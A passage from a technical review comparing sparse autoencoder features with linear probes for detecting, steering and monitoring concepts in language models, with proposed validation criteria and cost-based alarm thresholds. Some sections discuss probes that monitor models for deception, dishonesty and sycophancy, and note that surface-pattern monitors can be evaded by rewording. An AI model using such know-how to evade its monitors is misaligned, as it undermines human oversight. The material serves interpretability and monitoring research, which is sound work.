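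SAE probes also often did worse on eight tasks whose test texts differed from the training texts, for instance in language. The probe for detecting the phrase "living room" used eight features, including one labelled as objects and materials in scientific experiments. When Kantamneni and colleagues kept only the feature for mentions of living rooms, the AUROC on the changed texts rose by 0.024, so some of the probe's weakness came from features unrelated to the concept.

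Newer work also mostly finds that probes identify known concepts better than SAEs do. *SynthSAEBench* (2026) uses artificial activations, so the true properties are known. Probes trained on labelled examples reached an average F1 score of 0.974 on the most frequent properties, while the best SAE reached about 0.88. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, probes also did better unless two concepts correlated at more than 0.9 in the training data. But in *Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026), linear probes trained on some combinations of concepts fail on a new combination when the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

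A rare behaviour may have only a handful of positive examples. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes on one to ten of them, including probes on SAE features. Using all the available negative examples, instead of an equally small number, raised the AUROC of the five best probes by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on dishonesty. Doubling the positives with texts written by a language model helped about as much as doubling them with real ones. Adding ten or twenty times as many generated texts made the probes worse, apparently because they began to detect the style of those texts. A probe can therefore learn surface form, as a dictionary can, and needs the same tests with cues and renderings.

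An SAE probe may still be worth using despite some loss of accuracy if people need to see what it relies on. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) reports this trade-off for sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The SAE probe was less accurate than the one on raw activations, but it put nearly all its weight on a few features, so researchers could inspect them individually. A feature used as an alarm, though, should perform at least as well as a probe trained on the same examples when both are set to the false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate.

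### What laboratories have reported

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes how researchers turned activation probes from diagnostic tools into monitors for high-stakes conversations and deceptive intent. These monitors need little extra compute because they reuse activations the model already computes. The paper mentions SAEs, attention mechanisms and moving averages among the ways to improve probes. *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns* (Peng, Movva and colleagues, 2026) reports that, after the comparisons with simple baselines, Google DeepMind's interpretability team said it would give SAE research a lower priority.

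Anthropic's researchers have used closely related dictionaries to study which concepts a model represents while it adds numbers or completes a poem. Investigating particular outputs in this way needs much less evidence than an automatic alarm does, because people can check each finding before they act on it. With an alarm, people need to know the rates of misses and false alarms in advance.

### Why steering with a cue can change only the style

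In its usual form, steering replaces an activation x with

x′ = x + γmd

Here d is the feature's direction, m is its highest activation on a set of reference texts, and γ sets the strength. In the toy dictionary, the first number of an activation stands for the word "wait" and the second for backtracking. A model that is continuing with its current approach might have the activation (0, 0). Adding three units of the "wait" feature gives (3, 0), the activation for "Please wait by the entrance". The model is now more likely to write "wait", but the number for backtracking is still zero.

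Steering a model to write "wait" can improve its answers indirectly. The word becomes part of the text the model continues, and texts with "Wait," in the middle of a solution often go on to correct a mistake. Ma and colleagues point out that earlier work improved scores on reasoning tests with simple changes of wording. Better answers after steering would therefore not establish that the feature represents reasoning.

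They ran a small trial of their own on one layer of Gemma 3 12B. They steered with the three features that best separated mathematical reasoning from ordinary text, each at twice its highest activation, and measured accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition, and GPQA, a set of difficult multiple-choice science questions:

| Feature added | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
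| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

No feature improved either score. The fall from 37.9% to 13.6% is large, although the abstract calls the changes minimal. It is also well below the 25% expected from guessing on GPQA's four-option questions, so the steering probably disrupted the model's ability to give an answer at all. The trial didn't test random directions of the same length, which might have lowered the scores by a similar amount. The trial is good evidence that these features don't provide an easy way to improve reasoning, but weak evidence about what they represent.

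A more informative trial would count cue words and changes of course separately. The raters shouldn't know which outputs were steered, and they should judge whether the writer really abandoned one approach for another. These invented results show what to look for:

| Direction added | Outputs with "wait" | Outputs that change course |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 8% |
| Random, same length | 11% | 8% |
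| Cue feature | 70% | 9% |
| Concept feature | 25% | 40% |

### Choosing features by what they do

Researchers usually select features for steering because their activations track a behaviour. Guo, Li and Chen (2026), in *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, prove that such observations generally can't determine what an intervention will do. To apply one of their examples to cues, let x₁ be the strength of the cue and x₂ the strength of the concept. Suppose the two are equal in every observed text and the model's output F depends only on the concept, so F = x₂. The cue then predicts the output perfectly, with a slope of 1, but increasing x₁ alone does not change the output, and observing more texts of the same kind would not reveal this.

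The gradient ∇F measures how sensitive the model's output is to a small change in each part of the activation. Here it is 0 for x₁ and 1 for x₂, so the output is sensitive to small changes in x₂ but not in x₁. The predicted effect of an edit Δ is the average of Δ·∇F over the prompts, which takes one backward pass per prompt to compute.

Guo and colleagues tested this on four models and eleven tasks. When removing a feature had some effect, the gradient correctly predicted whether the output would rise or fall in 91% to 97% of cases, compared with 17% to 35% for a linear probe. The probe scored below 50% partly because it read only the last token. For the many features that fired earlier in the text, it predicted no effect, which the researchers counted as wrong. The gradient remained a good predictor when they steered at a feature's highest natural activation, but it failed for most features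 at five times that strength.

A feature's direction may also closely match a known property even though the feature never fires when that property is present. Bal calls such a feature causally inert. In Bal's more controlled run, 3 of the 18 features that passed a standard test of directional match were inert in a poor SAE (17%), as were 2 of 22 in a good one (9%). The abstract gives a rate of up to 77% for passing features in a poor SAE, but that figure comes from an earlier run and is 17 of all 22 matches, including many that did not pass the test. In a public dictionary for GPT-2 small, only 7 of 83 concepts had a passing match, and one of the seven was inert. These numbers are small, but they show that a matching direction doesn't guarantee that a feature detects the property.

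Researchers can test whether a model needs a feature for a task by removing the feature and measuring whether the model does worse. *Anytime-Valid Hypothesis Testing for Sparse Autoencoder Feature Validation* (Khera) ran each prompt with and without the feature and accumulated the evidence in an e-value, a number whose average is at most 1 if the feature has no effect. Researchers can stop collecting data at any time without invalidating the result. To keep the expected share of false discoveries among the accepted features at or below α, the procedure accepts the k features with the highest e-values if each e-value is at least K/(αk), where K is the number of candidates. With 89 candidates and α = 0.05, accepting six features requires each to have an e-value of at least about 297.

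Six of the 89 candidates passed on a task in which GPT-2 small must work out who receives something in a sentence. Five of them already had published interpretations that fit the task. The other 83 may still be relevant. Some may have had effects too small to detect, and others may carry information that other features also carry, as Cho and colleagues found for many single-token features.

Even a feature that matters to the output may not push it in the same direction in every context. In *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions*, Hoang, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026) removed features from Gemma-2-2B in different contexts and compared how the scores of all possible next tokens changed. They distinguish features tied to fixed information, such as a city's country, from features that support an operation, such as copying a word from earlier in the prompt. Of about 10,600 features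 of the first kind with enough data, 25 had one stable direction of effect. Of 239 features of the second kind, 3 did.

Removing nine features of the second kind together still reduced accuracy from 100% to 18.4% in one test, while removing nine similarly active features left it at 93.6% on average. The effect of the second kind varies because the right output varies. A feature that helps to copy words, for example, must favour "apple" in one prompt and "car" in another. Backtracking is similar, since a change of course may begin with almost any word. Requiring a concept feature to raise the same tokens everywhere would therefore be a mistake, and a feature that always raises "wait" may be suspect for that reason. A feature's effect should be measured by how it changes the meaning of longer outputs.

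Label scores are little help in choosing features to steer with. In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained 90 SAEs and compared how well each SAE's labels predicted its features' activations with how well those features steered the model. The rank correlation was 0.30, so the SAE with the better labels was better at steering in about 65% of pairs. The researchers then selected the features that most changed the model's confidence in its next token. These steered much better, but their steering performance had almost no correlation with label quality.

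Steering can also affect concepts that it should leave alone. *From Isolation to Entanglement* examines sentences that vary in voice, tense, sentiment and subject area. By the usual correlational measures, most SAE features responded to only one of these concepts, but steering with the best feature for one concept often changed the others. For one type of SAE in Gemma-2-2B, the target changed on average only a quarter as much as the seven to nine unrelated categories combined, so each of those categories changed roughly half as much as the target. The steering strength was five times the features' highest activation, and a gentler intervention might be more selective. Still, even if a feature fires only on backtracking, steering with it may change other behaviors too.

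### Proposed criteria

The following proposed criteria combine the tests of activation with the evidence on interventions. They are not an established standard. "In the output" means the test applies to what the model writes when steered with the feature, since a feature can steer well without detecting anything.

| Criterion | Evidence | Failure it rules out | Description | Monitoring | Steering |
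|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claim and rivals stated | A note, written before testing, that gives the concept, its range and the surface rules that could explain the activations | A label vague enough to fit any result | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Random baselines beaten | A clear gap over partly random dictionaries, and recurrence after retraining | A score that arises without learning | Yes | Yes | Yes, including random directions of equal length |
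| Cue alone insufficient | Little activation on new texts with the cue but not the concept | A word detector with a concept's label | Yes | Yes | In the output |
| Meaning sufficient in all deployed forms | A miss rate for each language, script and layout in use | Blind spots in some kinds of text | Within the range the label states | Yes | In the output |
| Trait-method criteria met | Closer agreement with itself across renderings than with features for other concepts | A feature that follows a shared form or another concept | Yes | Yes | No |
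| Nearby concepts rejected | Little activation on texts that contain only a neighbouring concept, such as hesitation | A label that is too narrow for what the feature detects | Yes | Yes | In the output |
| Causal effect on the concept | A change in the concept itself, beyond any change in cue words | An inert feature, or one that changes only style | Only if the label claims that the model uses the feature | No | Yes |
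| Recheck after changes | The same tests, repeated after any change to the model, the dictionary or the incoming texts | A result that no longer holds | If people still use the label | Yes | Yes |

A feature can be used to monitor a behaviour without having a causal effect on it, because the feature can reveal the behaviour even if removing the feature leaves the behaviour unchanged. The trait-method criteria concern what activates a feature, so a feature used only for steering doesn't need to meet them. If a system steers only when the feature fires, it uses the feature for both monitoring and steering, and the feature must meet the criteria for both.

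The recheck is easy to neglect because nothing visibly breaks. Further training may shift the model's activations while the dictionary stays the same, so a feature can keep its number and label but respond to different texts. Gao's false-alarm rates were nearly double the intended 10%, so a threshold can be wrong even for new cases from the same benchmark. Keeping the original test texts saves most of the work of rechecking, but a new language or product needs new texts.

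### Setting thresholds from the costs of error

The table gives no numerical cut-offs, because a tolerable error rate depends on what the errors cost. Let π be the share of texts with the behaviour, s the share of these that the feature catches, and f its false-alarm rate. Let B be the harm that catching one case prevents, and c the cost of reviewing one alarm. If reviewers always recognize a real case, the alarm is worthwhile when

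πsB > (πs + (1 − π)f)c

This is the same as requiring the share of correct alarms to exceed c/B. Solving for f gives the highest acceptable false-alarm rate:

f < πs(B − c) / ((1 − π)c)

For a behaviour in one text in 10,000, the limits are:

| Harm prevented per case, in units of one review | Limit if the feature catches 66% | Limit if it catches 32% |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65% | 0.32% |
| 500 | 3.3% | 1.6% |
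| 5,000 | 33% | 16% |

In the earlier example, with a false-alarm rate of 2%, the monitor is worth running in the first language but not in the second if catching a case is worth 500 reviews. The second language may still merit a different monitor. A detector that caught 66% of cases there would find 34 more per million texts, so the improvement would be worth up to 17,000 reviews per million texts.

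If catching a case is worth more than 10,000 reviews, reading every text is worthwhile, and a feature that misses a third of the cases isn't an adequate filter. Often, though, the number of reviewers limits how many texts can be read. It then makes more sense to fix the number of alarms and catch as many cases as possible within it, which is one of the two approaches Gao describes. A team that can read 1,000 alarms per million texts needs a false-alarm rate of about 0.09% in the first language.

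The same reasoning applies to steering. Suppose steering corrects four answers in every hundred and spoils one. It is worthwhile only if the spoiled answer does less harm than the four corrections do good. If a spoiled answer does as much harm as ten corrections do good, steering that corrects four answers in every hundred may spoil no more than 0.4.

### Is this too strict?

Few features would meet all the criteria for describing a concept, judging by Ma and colleagues' search for reasoning features. One could object that such a strict standard is of no practical use, especially for rare behaviours with too few examples for a trait-method matrix.

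The objection has some force against requiring a feature to pass every test in the table. But a feature that fails one test can often pass under a narrower label, such as "backtracking in English". Where examples are scarce, a team can report the uncertainty and have people check every alarm. If no single feature tracks the concept, the team can apply the tests to a group of features or to a probe on them. The criteria do rule out automatic action based on an untested label.

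A surface feature can also be useful for monitoring. Many attacks on chatbots reuse the same template, and a feature that recognizes the template may catch them reliably. Such a feature doesn't have to respond to meaning, as long as its label names the surface pattern. Its error rates need to be known, and it should outperform an ordinary text search, which takes less compute and is easier to understand. It is a poor choice against people who know about it, because they can change the wording.

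Even the weak monitor in the example could serve as a first filter. If a slower check then examined all 20,064 alarms in the first language, recognized 95% of the real cases and wrongly flagged 0.1% of the rest, it would pass on about 63 real cases and 20 false ones, so 76% of the remaining alarms would be correct. This works only if the second check doesn't respond to the same cue. If it wrongly flagged 10% of the texts with that cue, it would pass on about 2,000 false alarms, and only 3% of the remaining alarms would be correct.

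### The case for using dictionaries to discover concepts

Peng and colleagues argue that the tasks on which SAEs have done worse than probes are ones where SAEs have no particular advantage. In detection and steering, people specify the concept beforehand. An SAE's reconstruction of an activation can lose information but cannot add any, so a probe on the original activation has more information to use. Language models are already trained to follow instructions, so a simple prompt is hard to beat for steering. In a benchmark they discuss, both prompting and fine-tuning steered models better than SAE features did.

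Dictionaries are more useful when nobody knows which concept to look for. A probe can't show what makes people click on a headline until someone proposes a concept to test, whereas a dictionary supplies thousands of candidates to compare with the number of clicks. The same approach could find misleading correlations in a medical prediction model or concepts that bias a model's decisions. Peng and colleagues don't rule out using dictionaries for detection and steering, and they cite some encouraging recent results for both.

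This division of labour fits the evidence well, but discovery still requires separating form from meaning. Peng and colleagues list discovered concepts such as "economic inequality" and "climate change or global warming", but also "a person named Katie or Kathryn" and "something that ends in 'it'". If a feature labelled "economic inequality" actually detects one stock phrase, a newspaper might conclude that readers care about the subject when they are only responding to the phrase.

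Such a mistake does less harm in discovery than in monitoring, because discovery produces a hypothesis that people can test before they rely on it. They could write pairs of headlines on the same subject, one with the phrase and one without, and compare the clicks. A researcher could also use a dictionary to notice that a model backtracks in some unexpected situation, collect varied examples of this backtracking, and train a probe to detect it.
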